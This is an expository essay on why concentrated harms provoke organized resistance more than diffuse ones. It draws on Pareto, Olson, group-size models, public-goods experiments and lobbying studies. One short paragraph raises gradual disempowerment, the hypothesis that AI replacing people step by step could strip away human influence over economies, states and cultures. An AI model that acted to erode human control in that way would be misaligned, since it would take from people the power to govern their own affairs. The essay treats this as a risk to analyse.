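# Concentrated and Diffuse Harms: Which Losses Provoke Organized Resistance

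## What makes a harm concentrated or diffuse

A concentrated harm is a loss that falls heavily on each of a fairly small number of people or firms. A diffuse harm is a loss spread over so many people that each bears little of it, even if the total is large. Economists and political scientists use the distinction to explain why some losses lead their victims to organize, while others as large or larger meet hardly any opposition. In a passage that Esteban and Ray quote in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. He expected that the recipient would work hard to get the measure, the thousand would resist weakly, and the recipient would probably win.

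The two sides have the same amount of money at stake, and the thousand would easily win a vote. But each person decides whether to act based on what the measure is worth to them. The gainer can spend 400 francs on lawyers, pamphlets and dinners with ministers and still come out 600 ahead. Each loser can save only one franc, which is less than the train fare to the capital.

A thousand people who would each lose a franc might fail to defeat the measure even if ten francs were enough to do it. Together they would be 990 francs better off, but anyone who paid the whole bill alone would spend ten francs to save one. If they split it evenly, each would pay a centime and keep ninety-nine. But somebody would still have to find the thousand, explain the matter and collect the centimes, which could easily cost more than ten francs. Each person could also reason that one missing centime would make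 no difference.

If the measure instead took a thousand francs from one person and gave one franc to each of a thousand people, then by the same reasoning we would expect a hard fight against it. The victim would have a strong reason to spend heavily on opposing it, while the beneficiaries would have little reason to defend their franc. In this sense, a concentrated harm should provoke more resistance than a diffuse harm of equal total size.

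Pareto was trying to explain tariffs. He had run an ironworks in Tuscany before he became a professor and, as Mingardi (2018), in *Liberty and Cynicism*, recounts, Italy's turn towards protection got in the way of his plans for the business. A tariff on imports brings a few producers a large gain and costs each consumer a little, so it fits the franc example well. Pareto did not think that the sum was the whole explanation, though. Legris and Ragni (2011), in *Le statut conceptuel du libre échange chez Walras et chez Pareto*, find four groups of supporters in his account of why protection lasts:

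- landowners who hope for higher rents
- politicians who want the revenue
- nationalists who believe, or pretend to believe, that tariffs defend the country
- people who see democracy stripping the rich, lack the courage to say so, and protect their interests by a roundabout route

The nationalists may have no money at stake, so even in Pareto's case some of the winning side's strength came from sentiment, which his example in francs doesn't count. The example is also a thought experiment. It establishes an incentive but doesn't show how often the one person beats the thousand in practice.

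### Five features of a harm

Actual harms vary in the size of each person's loss, the number of people who share it, whether they know about it, whether they know who has what they lost, and whether they lost it all at once. Pareto specified only the first two. Readers can easily fill in the other three without noticing, and imagine that the thousand know the franc is gone, know who has it, and lost it on a single day.

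- Size is what a victim weighs against the cost of acting. It depends on means as well as money, since a loss that a banker would ignore can ruin a laborer.
- Number is a separate matter, and a figure for total harm hides both. A loss of ten million francs might mean ten bankrupt firms or ten million people who are each a franc short.
- Visibility is whether the victims notice that they have lost anything. A shopper sees the price of sugar, and does not see the lower price that the shop would have charged without the tariff.
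- Traceability is the ease with which people can connect a harm to a decision and to whoever made it. Someone can be well aware of being poorer and have no idea whom to blame.
- Suddenness is how fast the loss arrives. An employer can cut wages by a fifth in one morning, or let them fall behind prices by one percent a year for two decades and end up in roughly the same place.

People usually call a harm concentrated when it resembles a factory closure, in which a few hundred families each suffer a heavy loss, on a known date, because of a company they can identify. "Diffuse" suggests a small loss for each of many people, with no clear date or responsible party. These features often occur together, but even the size of each loss and the number of people affected can vary independently. A currency collapse that wipes out the savings of millions of households fits neither definition, because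 the loss is both heavy for each household and widely shared.

An everyday case helps distinguish the remaining factors. A woman who has lived beside a busy road for thirty years develops a chronic lung disease. Her loss is many thousands of times larger than Pareto's franc. She knows she is ill but can't see what caused it. The fumes came from millions of journeys by drivers she never met, on a road that officials planned before she moved in, and her doctor cannot rule out her old workplace, her kitchen stove or her genes. Some of her neighbors are ill too, and nobody can say which of them would have been healthy elsewhere. The timing is also mixed, because the damage built up over decades but the diagnosis took an afternoon.

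Compare her with the customers of a bank that wrongly charges a million accounts one franc each. Each customer's loss is trivial, but it appears on their statement with the date and the bank's name. The woman should be far more likely to fight than the customers if resistance depends on the size of the loss per person, but less likely if it depends on traceability, because they have an opponent and she has none. The claim that people resist concentrated harms therefore gives no definite prediction for either case until someone specifies which feature drives resistance.

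### Why stopping a harm is a collective good

For the thousand losers, defeat of the measure would be a collective good, a benefit that everyone in a group receives if anyone does, whether or not they helped to obtain it. If the measure fails, all thousand keep their franc, and the campaigners can't limit that benefit to those who paid. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of cleaner air. If most drivers pay a little extra for cars that pollute less, a driver who paid nothing breathes the better air too. A theater performance is different, although the whole audience enjoys it together, because the theater can turn away anyone without a ticket.

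A free rider is someone who enjoys a collective good without helping to obtain it. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives three conditions under which each member of a group may have an incentive to do this: the member's benefit depends mainly on how much the others contribute, the member is likely to give up more by contributing than the contribution brings back, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. All three hold for Pareto's thousand. Each can reason that keeping the franc depends on whether the others fight the measure, and that contributing one centime will not change the outcome.

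The entry separates two outcomes. In one, some people produce the good and others enjoy it without contributing. In the other, everybody reasons this way and nobody produces the good, so there is a free rider problem without any free riders. The second outcome is the one to watch for with diffuse harms. It is harder to observe because there is no campaign and there are no shirkers to count, so from outside the group looks much like people who do not mind the harm.

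David Hume made this observation before Pareto. He wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Better communication might solve the first problem without solving the second. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on the incentive to shift the burden, arguing that the problem grows worse as groups grow larger.

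Sometimes people produce a collective good by refraining from an act rather than by contributing, so the same people can be both victims and culprits. Pareto described this case too, in 1916. If everyone refrains, everyone gains, but if one person goes ahead, the community loses very little and that person gains far more than their share of the damage. Each driver on the busy road is in this position, and the woman with the lung disease may be too, if she owns a car. Organizing against a harm is awkward when most of the people one would need to recruit help cause it.

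However, not every unopposed harm is a free rider problem. According to the Stanford entry, climate change is one among nations, because they persist through time and would all eventually be better off if all cut their emissions. It may not be one among people now alive, because the older and richer people who use the most resources pass most of the harm to the young and to poor people not yet born, and so would not themselves gain from restraint. Subscription schemes and recruiting drives would not fix this, because many of the victims do not exist yet.

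### Organized resistance, hostile opinion and private exit

Organized resistance is sustained joint action against a harm, such as lobbying, litigation, strikes, protest or campaigning. It is easy to confuse with hostile opinion and with private exit, which means avoiding the harm without trying to stop it. A consumer who tells a pollster that the sugar tariff is a disgrace has expressed a hostile opinion, and one who drives across the border to buy sugar has made a private exit. A consumer who joins a league for repeal and stays active in it is taking part in organized resistance.

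Free riding is a problem only for organized resistance, where one person puts in the time and money and the whole group shares the result. Holding an opinion takes almost no effort, so people can have one about any loss they notice, however small. Exit can be expensive, but whoever pays for it gets the benefit. A family that moves away from a busy road breathes cleaner air whether or not the neighbors follow. Exit can also make organizing harder if the families with the most money and the strongest feelings about the road leave first.

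Evidence about harms often measures only one of three responses. Surveys record opinion, sales figures and house moves record exit, and counts of lawsuits, strikes or lobbying groups record organized resistance. All of Pareto's thousand might call the measure theft without one of them writing a letter, or ten might sue while the other 990 have never heard of it. A poll that finds large majorities against something is therefore weak evidence that anybody will spend time or money to stop it. The absence of a campaign is also weak evidence that people are content, since they may have left, failed to notice, or waited for one another to act.

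Pareto argued, in a passage quoted by Legris and Ragni, that even if every citizen learned as they learn the alphabet that protection always destroys wealth, protection would lose so few supporters, and free trade would gain so few, that the effect would be close to nothing. His argument has some merit. A steelmaker who profits from a tariff can accept that the country as a whole loses and still want the tariff, and a consumer who learns the truth still has only a franc at stake.

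As a flat rule, though, it fits badly with a case Pareto knew well. Mingardi notes that the younger Pareto admired the Anti-Corn Law League for its success in winning over the public. The League campaigned against British tariffs on imported grain, which raised the price of bread for nearly everyone, and Parliament repealed them in 1846. The case shows that a harm shared by most of a country can meet organized resistance, and that public opinion may count for more once an organization exists to use it, though one success does not refute the incentive. The harm may also have been less diffuse than it appears, since poor families spent so much of their budgets on bread.

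Some AI harms have clear victims, such as an illustrator whose clients switch to generated images or a household next to a noisy data center. A general loss of human influence might not feel like a personal loss to anyone. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that replacing people with AI step by step could remove human influence over economies, states and cultures without a sudden takeover.

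What features of a loss, and what circumstances of the people who bear it, lead them to organize against it? Which of the losses that AI may bring are people likely to resist?

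## Why people who share a loss may not act together

Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and self-interested, because each of them weighs only their own gain against what they would have to give up. He was challenging an assumption he found throughout the social sciences, that groups further their common interests much as individuals further their own. Marxists expected this of classes, and many American political scientists expected it of pressure groups.

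### When one member will pay for everyone

If a campaign that costs C succeeds, the group gains V in total, and one member receives a fraction F of that gain. That member gains F × V, and so would benefit from paying the full cost alone if F × V is greater than C or, equivalently, if F is greater than C/V.

Suppose a new measure would cause a $100 million loss and a $1 million campaign would certainly stop it. The ratio of the campaign's cost to the total loss, C/V, is then one percent, so anyone who bears more than one percent of the loss would rather pay for the whole campaign than go without it.

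If ten firms would lose $10 million each, any one of them could pay the whole $1 million and still be $9 million better off. Each would prefer a rival to pay, and all ten might hold back for a while, mistakenly believing that another will step in. Olson doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever, but if the measure has a deadline, a delay could be enough for them to lose.

If the same loss were spread over a million people, each would lose $100. Like Pareto's thousand, they would all gain by splitting the bill, at $1 each, but none of them would pay it alone. If every extra dollar raises the chance of success by one in a million, a dollar buys $10 of expected savings for one of the ten firms but a hundredth of a cent for one of the million people. In both cases it is worth $100 to the group as a whole, so the campaign is an equally good investment for either group, but only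 the firms have a reason to make it.

The campaign will fail if nobody sends the dollar, but Olson argued that this gives a person reason to send it only if their refusal would lead others to refuse too. In a group of a million, nobody notices one missing dollar, so nobody changes their plans because of it.

He also considered a friendly critic's suggestion that an organization could ask for pledges and go ahead only if everybody, or nearly everybody, signed. But a person who expects enough others to sign has no reason to do so. If the rule requires every signature, each person can threaten to block the campaign unless paid.

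Olson didn't think that strong feeling would change much. He pointed to the national state, which can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and provides law and order that nearly everyone needs. Even so, he observed, no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions. This is weaker evidence about a campaign against one measure, because a state needs very large sums every year and such a campaign needs far less.

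### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether anyone in them has a reason to act:

- A privileged group has at least one member who would gain from paying the whole cost. The ten firms are an example.
- An intermediate group has no such member, but is small enough that the others notice whether each member helps. If the campaign cost $20 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but three could split the bill and each come out ahead. Olson thought that such a group might or might not succeed, and that it would need at least some coordination.
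- A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the rest. The million people are an example. Olson held that they would not get the collective good without coercion or some separate reward.

A group's size is only a rough guide to its type. Suppose one company bears $2 million of the loss and a million other people bear $98 each. The company would pay for the whole campaign by itself, so this is a privileged group with a million and one members. The other million avoid their $98 losses without contributing, an example of what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. This is also one way a widely shared harm can meet well-funded opposition.

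Even privileged groups tend to spend too little. Suppose a bigger campaign would prevent more of the loss. Each of the ten firms gets a tenth of what the industry saves, so it stops spending when another dollar would save the industry less than $10. The industry as a whole would gain from more spending until another dollar saved only a dollar. A firm with half the industry's stake would keep spending until another dollar saved only $2, and once it stopped, its smaller rivals would have no reason to add anything.

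Larger groups are also more expensive to organize. At a dollar a letter, writing to a million people costs a million dollars, as much as the campaign itself. Olson concluded that the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests, a claim now known as the group-size paradox.

### Selective incentives and by-product lobbying

Some very large groups do have powerful lobbies. Olson argued that the members of these organizations mostly don't join in order to support the lobbying. They join because of a selective incentive, which is a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes to the group's effort. It has to be worth more to each member than their share of the cost. An entry for an economics dictionary, Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives several examples:

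- Unions often make membership a condition of employment, and use picket lines to control the supply of labor during a strike.
- American farm organizations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers receive from associated cooperatives and insurance companies.
- Associations of doctors and lawyers offer their members journals, certification, referrals and insurance.

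On this view, lobbying is a by-product. An association could sell each of the million people an insurance policy for $30 that costs $29 to provide, and spend the difference on the $1 million campaign. Customers would buy the policy for the insurance and wouldn't need to know about the campaign. But a rival insurer that doesn't lobby could sell the same policy for $29. The association therefore needs an advantage that a rival can't easily copy, such as legal compulsion or control over who may practice a profession.

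If this is right, resistance to a harm depends a good deal on what else the victims have in common. When a loss occurs, a million union members already have an office, a mailing list and a flow of dues, while a million shoppers have none of these. The unemployed are especially weak because, as Olson pointed out, they can't make membership a condition of a job and don't gather at a workplace where they could set up a picket line. Doctors and lawyers usually organized before unions emerged, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson concluded that collective action overall tends to favor people who are already well placed.

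Under this theory, an organization that attracts members by offering good insurance could also run a large campaign about a harm that hardly bothers them. The size of a campaign may therefore be a poor measure of how much people mind the harm.

### Losses that do not shrink when more people share them

The $100 million example has a fixed total, so each person's loss must fall as the number of victims rises. It therefore combines the effect of having more people with the effect of each having less at stake. If every victim would instead lose $10 million regardless of the group's size, each member of a group of a million would rather pay for the $1 million campaign alone than go without it.

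How a group's size affects its total effort depends heavily on whether the good it seeks shrinks as more people share it. Each new claimant on a fixed compensation fund leaves less for the rest, while one neighbor can breathe cleaner air without leaving less for another. According to what Esteban and Ray call the common wisdom, which they trace back at least to work by John Chamberlin in 1974, each member contributes less as a group grows, whichever kind of good it seeks. The total effort falls if the members must divide the good, but rises if they can share it without dilution. Olson's conclusion would then hold for the compensation fund but not for cleaner air.

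The sociologists Oliver and Marwell made a similar argument about costs in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They asked whether a good costs more to provide when more people share it. In one of their examples, a member of a university department considers buying a $500 computer terminal for all its members to use. The buyer would get a tenth of the benefit in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of a hundred. The purchase is therefore harder to justify in the larger department, where the buyer would have to value full access at more than $50,000, compared with more than $5,000 in the smaller one.

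Oliver and Marwell thought that few collective goods are like this, and that campaigns over government policy usually aren't. Winning a tax loophole may take the same lobbying whether it benefits one company or a thousand. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but passing a law that makes them clean it up doesn't necessarily cost more. More polluters may put up a harder fight against the law, which would make the campaign more expensive, but its cost probably still rises more slowly than the number of people it would help.

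If the cost is fixed, larger groups have an advantage because they are more likely to include someone with unusual interest and means. Oliver and Marwell imagined that one computer user in a hundred was willing and able to pay the whole fee for connecting a site to BITNET, an early computer network. The chance that a site has at least one such person is about 10 percent with ten users, about 60 percent with a hundred, and nearly 100 percent with a thousand.

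A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell calculated how many people it would take to buy a $125 software package if the average user would give $5. If everyone would give exactly $5, it would take 25 people, whatever the group's size. In one example where some would give much more than others, it would take 15 people in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more of the rare people who would give $15 or $20.

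None of this helps a million people who would each lose exactly $100. Oliver and Marwell agreed that collective action generally won't happen in a group of any size if everyone's interest or resources are equally small. Members with unusually large interest or resources also have to find one another. People whose homes lie in the path of a planned expressway are already neighbors, but ten people scattered across a city may never meet, even if each is ready to give six months to a campaign.

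Olson noted the exception in a footnote, describing a large group whose members want something so cheap that any one of them would pay for it. He called the case trivial in practice, on the empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want generally cost more than any one member would gain from them. That seems reasonable for a tariff that costs each shopper a few dollars, but it is much less obvious for a harm that ruins some of its victims and barely affects the rest. Many harms that look diffuse on average are distributed this unevenly.

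### When a little effort is cheap

Even when the members must divide the prize, whether the group-size paradox holds depends on how quickly the burden of effort rises. In the example so far, each dollar costs the giver a dollar, however much they have already given. Esteban and Ray allowed each further unit of effort to be a greater burden than the last. This assumption is natural for time, because there are only 24 hours in a day, and for money if people can't borrow freely to pay for lobbying. Several groups compete in their model, and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

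The result depends on the elasticity of the marginal cost of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which the burden of one more unit rises when effort rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 0, every hour is equally burdensome, while at 1, the twentieth hour is twice as burdensome as the tenth. Once the elasticity reaches 1, a larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one, even if its members must divide the prize, and above 1 it is more likely to win. Below 1, a larger group can still be more likely to win if enough of the prize can be shared without reducing what each member gets.

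If the ten firms and the million people in the earlier example all have the same cost curve, with an elasticity of 1, and face the same opposition, the two groups supply the same total effort. Each person has a hundred-thousandth as much at stake as a firm, so each stops when another minute costs a hundred-thousandth as much, which happens after a hundred-thousandth of the effort. If each firm puts in 1,000 hours, each person puts in 36 seconds, and each group supplies 10,000 hours in total. At a higher elasticity, effort falls less steeply than the stake, so the million people would supply more than the firms.

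Esteban and Ray suggested that this should matter most for poor groups, which campaign with time more than money and find it harder to borrow. Even if a large group wins more often, each of its members can expect to gain less than a member of a small group when the groups compete for a prize of the same total value and the winners must divide all of it.

It is also hard to imagine anybody giving just 36 seconds to a political campaign, since finding out what the measure is would take longer than that. The calculation only works if the first moments of effort are almost no burden. In *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, Pecorino and Temimi (2008) dropped this assumption by adding a small fixed cost of taking part. They found that large groups then fail to provide the good if it is sufficiently rival, meaning one member's enjoyment leaves less for the others.

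In the example, a person who supplies a millionth of the group's effort raises its chance of winning by at most about one in a million, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to someone with $100 at stake. The time it takes to read a leaflet is worth more than that. Olson's pessimism is therefore still justified for small losses of money that add up to a fixed total. It is less justified for something like clean air, where each person's stake does not shrink as the group grows.

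### How many people have to take part

Some campaigns need a certain number of people, such as signatories, marchers or strikers, and one rich member can't replace them. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies a group of n members who all receive the same benefit if at least m of them take part. The benefit to each member doesn't shrink as the group grows. Each member knows how much of a burden taking part would be for them, but not for the others. This burden ranges from nothing to more than the benefit is worth. Without an organization, members all decide at the same time and can't communicate.

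If a campaign needs m members to succeed, one member's effort changes the outcome only if exactly m − 1 others take part. With fewer, the campaign fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. A member therefore takes part only if the burden of doing so is less than their benefit from success multiplied by the chance that their effort decides the outcome.

If m grows more slowly than n to the power 2/3, the probability of success approaches 1 as the group grows. If m grows faster than that, success becomes impossible because nobody takes part once the group passes some finite size. The first result holds only in the best equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which no member would do better by changing only their own choice. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody acts because nobody expects anyone else to.

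The power of 2/3 comes from the chance of being decisive, which at best shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The number of members whose costs are low enough for them to join is then roughly proportional to n/√m. The campaign needs this number to keep up with m, which is possible only if m√m grows no faster than n, or equivalently, if m grows no faster than n^(2/3).

For a group of 1,000, n to the power 2/3 is 100, and for a group of a million it is 10,000, so the required share of the group falls from ten percent to one percent. The result is about rates of growth, so an actual group of 1,000 could succeed if it needs 101 people or fail if it needs 99. Its exact threshold depends on the size of the benefit and the spread of the costs.

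This suggests that the method of resistance matters as well as the harm. A lawsuit may need only one plaintiff, however many people share the injury, while a strike may need half the workforce, so the number of strikers required grows in proportion to the group.

An organizer can improve the odds without paying or forcing anybody. In what Battaglini and Palfrey call a volunteer-based organization, the organizer asks who would be willing to take part. If at least m people volunteer, the organizer picks exactly m of them at random and asks only those to act. Otherwise, nobody has to do anything.

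This keeps people from wasting effort on a campaign that is bound to fail or already has enough participants. It also makes people more willing to volunteer, so the group reaches its target more often. Anyone the organizer picks has a good reason to turn up, because they know that exactly m − 1 others are coming and that the campaign will fail if they stay away. A milder version of Olson's objection to pledges still applies, because a person may decline to volunteer in the hope that enough others will.

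An organization can greatly increase a group's chance of success. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, the benefit to each member is 80 percent of the highest possible cost, and a group of n people needs m = 0.2n^0.85 of them to act. Without an organization, nobody acts once the group has 200 members, but with one, the chance of success is still above 20 percent in groups of more than 10,000, where the campaign needs about 500 people.

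The advantage disappears as the group grows without bound. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that if the required number of participants, m, grows faster than the group size, n, to the power 2/3, the chance of success falls towards zero under any arrangement that relies on communication alone and leaves people free to refuse. When they added a cost of setting up the organization, groups beyond a certain size never formed one. They concluded that a group as large as a nation would need some form of coercion, such as taxes, unless m grows slowly enough for people to succeed without any organization.

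All of these results assume that nobody enjoys taking part. Battaglini and Palfrey noted that if a fixed fraction of people do, a large enough group will succeed, with or without an organization, whenever the number of participants needed grows more slowly than the group. If one person in 500 likes campaigning, a group of a million has 2,000 willing campaigners and will succeed if that is enough, even if everyone else stays at home.

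## How often large groups organize and win

Olson expected the members of a latent group to contribute nothing unless someone compelled or rewarded them. Economists test this with a public-goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including those who gave nothing. A member who starts with z and contributes b ends up with

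(z − b) + α × B

where B is the group's total contribution and α is the marginal per capita return, or what each member gets back from one unit contributed. If α is less than 1, a person loses money by contributing. If α is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of members, the group gains. The experimenter sets α between these two values, so each member does best by keeping everything, but they all do better if everyone gives than if nobody does.

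Suppose that 100 people have 120 cents each and α is 0.02. Someone who contributes a cent gets back 0.02 cents, while the group as a whole gets two cents. Everyone finishes with 240 cents if they all contribute everything, and with 120 if nobody contributes. If one person keeps everything and the other 99 contribute everything, that person finishes with nearly 358 cents.

### Giving to a common pot

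Most of these experiments use four to six people and a return between 0.25 and 0.7, so they are a weak test of a theory about large groups. Isaac, Walker and Williams tested much larger groups in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994). Seven of their groups had 40 members and a return of 0.03. Members gave less at the start than in groups of 40 with a return of 0.30 or 0.75, and their contributions fell faster. Six of the seven groups played over several days for extra course credit. The other played for cash in a single session, and its contributions fell to about 5 percent by the fifth round and to nothing by the tenth, much as Olson would have predicted.

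One group isn't much evidence. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) ran a far bigger test in *Public good provision by large groups*, linking laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play at once. In the first series, each of the 2,840 participants received 120 euro cents per round, played ten rounds with the same people, and saw the group's average contribution after each round. The table shows the share of their money that members contributed.

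| Group size | Return to each member (α) | Value of one cent to the whole group | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 cents | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 cents | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 cents | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 cents | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 cents | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

People in large groups give even when they get back only two or four cents for every euro they give. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in groups of every size. The usual explanation is that many people are willing to give if others do, and give less when they learn that others are giving less.

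Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a collective good just as small ones can, but their results support Olson more than that conclusion suggests. When each cent contributed was worth two cents to the group, groups of 100 gave half as much as groups of eight. Groups of 100 came close to matching those groups of eight only when each cent was worth four cents to the group, and even then their contributions had fallen further by the last round.

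Still, spreading the same benefit over more people didn't always reduce giving. In a second series, each cent given was worth 1.2 cents in total to groups of 20 and 30, the same as in the groups of 60 with the lower return. Groups of 20 gave 12.0 percent, groups of 30 gave 10.3 percent, and groups of 60 gave 11.1 percent. When the return to each member stayed the same, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60, which fits the view that group size does no harm when the good doesn't shrink as more people share it.

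Weimann and colleagues think that people give when the advantage of cooperating is salient, meaning that it stands out to them and they expect others to notice it too. They approximate salience by the gap between the return, α, and 1/N, the return at which a group of N people just breaks even. The gap is 0.01 both for 100 people with a return of 0.02 and for 20 people with a return of 0.06, and these groups contributed nearly the same share (13.4 and 12.0 percent). Across all the treatments, the gap usually predicted contributions better than group size or the return alone. But the researchers didn't measure what players noticed, and a rival measure, the share of members who must give before the givers are better off than if nobody had given, predicted best in two of the 12 comparisons.

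A laboratory game leaves out much of what makes a campaign hard. The players don't have to discover that they share a problem, find one another or agree on a plan. They face no organized opponent who spends more when they do. Every cent they contribute produces some benefit, whereas a campaign that falls just short may achieve nothing. The players also get a much higher return on what they give. In the earlier example of a million people who each stand to lose $100, each dollar given returned a hundredth of a cent to the giver, 1/200 of the lowest return that Weimann and colleagues tested.

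The game is also unrealistic about small groups because it leaves out the main advantages that Olson claimed for them. Its players can't talk or identify one another, and none of them would gain from paying for the whole good alone. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that talking face to face makes people cooperate much more. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that people give nothing when their gift hardly benefits them, but they provide little evidence about whether ten firms will organize better than a million shoppers.

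### Who has a lobby

According to *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2012), groups representing business accounted for roughly 70 percent of spending by organized interests in Washington. A directory of Washington lobbyists listed about 14,000 organizations, twice as many as in 1981. Almost half of them represented business throughout that period, and more than a third were individual corporations.

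*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) defines citizen groups as organizations for a cause with no direct connection to a business or profession. They made up about 14 percent of the organizations that filed federal lobbying reports in 1996, while businesses made up more than 40 percent. Among the groups that played a major part in the issues studied, citizen groups spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with about $1.05 million for individual businesses.

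Citizen groups are more prominent than these figures suggest. When the researchers asked lobbyists and officials to say who mattered on an issue, 26 percent of the organizations they named were citizen groups and 14 percent were individual businesses. But one citizen group may have to cover banking, coal and car emissions with a few staff, while the American Petroleum Institute had about 270 people and dealt only with petroleum.

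Olson's theory predicts roughly this pattern, although it's hard to know what a fair share would be, because one consumer group may represent millions of people, while a hundred companies with a lobbyist each may all want the same thing. Citizen groups also include some, such as the National Rifle Association, that don't represent victims of a diffuse harm. Still, hundreds of citizen groups exist, some funded by foundation grants rather than members' dues, so large groups can organize to some extent.

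The subjects lobbyists work on may be better evidence of who is missing from lobbying. Crime was the American public's top concern during the study, followed by the economy, but about a fifth of the lobbying issues were about health care, and environmental policy was the next most common subject. Baumgartner and colleagues found that citizen groups mostly pursued the environmental movement's concerns, and seldom those of the poor or the unemployed. Olson had singled out the unemployed as especially difficult to organize.

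### Who gets what they want

Journalists tend to write about lobbying when it has worked, so famous cases can't show how often it works. Baumgartner and colleagues drew a random sample of organizations, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave 98 issues with a total of 214 sides. A side included everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. The researchers followed each issue for about four years.

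Neither money nor membership size predicted the winner much better than chance. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of the issues, the side that gave more in campaign contributions on 47 percent, and the side with more members on 53 percent.

One reason is that rich and poor groups were often on the same side. A three percent tax on telephone service was a typical diffuse harm because it cost each customer only a little. Phone companies paid for the whole campaign against it and recruited dozens of citizen groups, including several representing Mexican Americans, who reported especially high long-distance bills. A coalition member explained that "you have to put a human face on this". The campaign failed during the study, so its richest and poorest members all counted as losers.

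Another reason is that a strong campaign tends to provoke a strong reply. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. That side won six of the seven times it defended existing policy and five of the 12 times it wanted change. The second rate is hardly better than the roughly 40 percent of all issues on which policy changed. These numbers are small, but money seems more useful for blocking a change than for making one.

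Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. This advantage can help a factory owner who opposes a new pollution rule or residents who oppose a new factory. It works against people already suffering from a harm that the law allows, because their opponents only have to prevent change.

In *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues used the same 98 issues to see how business fared against different opponents. According to The Hill, when business and citizen groups were on opposite sides, citizen groups won 56 percent of the time after two years and business won 24 percent. After four years, each won about 40 percent of the time. Because the citizen groups' lead had disappeared by the fourth year, any fixed cutoff should be treated with caution. In *"Lobbying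 and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to the issues to ask whether the winners are still the winners.

Business did worse in a study of the European Union. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, took 70 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed between 2008 and 2010. They asked the officials responsible to place each lobby on a scale from 0 to 100 for every disputed issue. The officials also marked the final outcome and the reversion point, which is where policy would have ended up if the proposal had failed. This produced 1,043 lobbying positions on 112 issues, more than 60 percent of them held by business. A lobby's success score is

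(distance from its position to the reversion point) − (distance from its position to the outcome)

For example, tire and car manufacturers wanted no reduction in the noise limit for tires. This was also the reversion point, so both were at 0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels, which was at 100. The law ended up at 75 on this scale, so the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75 and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

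If a win or loss means a move of more than five points, 65 percent of citizen groups won and 12 percent lost, compared with 39 percent and 44 percent of business lobbies. The gap disappeared when lobbies disagreed little with one another or when the European Parliament only had to be consulted. Business did worst when lobbies clashed openly and the Parliament's elected members had a vote.

### Why winning is not the same as influence

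A lobby has influence if the outcome would have been different without it. The success score doesn't measure influence, because it also counts lobbies that wanted what was going to happen anyway. The Commission mostly proposes regulation, and it avoids proposals it expects to fail. Of 125 proposals it introduced in 2008, 108 became law and only eight lapsed or were withdrawn. Citizen groups usually wanted more regulation and business usually wanted less, so citizen groups could expect to score well even if nobody had listened to them.

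A lobby can also have influence and still score badly. Suppose officials plan to set a rule at 80, and an industry that wants no rule persuades them to set it at 50. The industry's score is −50, even though its lobbying moved the rule 30 points toward what it wanted.

The result depends heavily on how success is measured. The median outcome was 50, while the median position was 27 for business and 100 for citizen groups. Citizen groups gained far more than business compared with having no new law (the reversion point), but business ended up closer to what it had asked for. Dür and colleagues had good reason to measure from the reversion point, since that is how much each side stood to gain or lose. However, their result doesn't mean that Europe's laws are closer to what citizen groups want than to what business wants.

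The choice of issues can mislead in a similar way. Nearly all the European proposals had to appear in at least two of five newspapers to enter the sample. If business does best when few people are watching, this filter removed many of its likely victories. The study also covered only what happened after the Commission made a proposal, so it missed any ideas that business had already blocked. But Dür and colleagues point out that business often strongly opposed the proposals the Commission did make, which suggests that it didn't control the agenda.

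The American sample included both obscure and famous issues, but it leaned towards Congress. A Cato Institute review of the book objected that organized interests may have more power in administrative agencies, where a broad coalition is less likely to form against them. Agency officials took part in many of the 98 issues, but the researchers thought they had probably undercounted disputes that took place only inside an agency.

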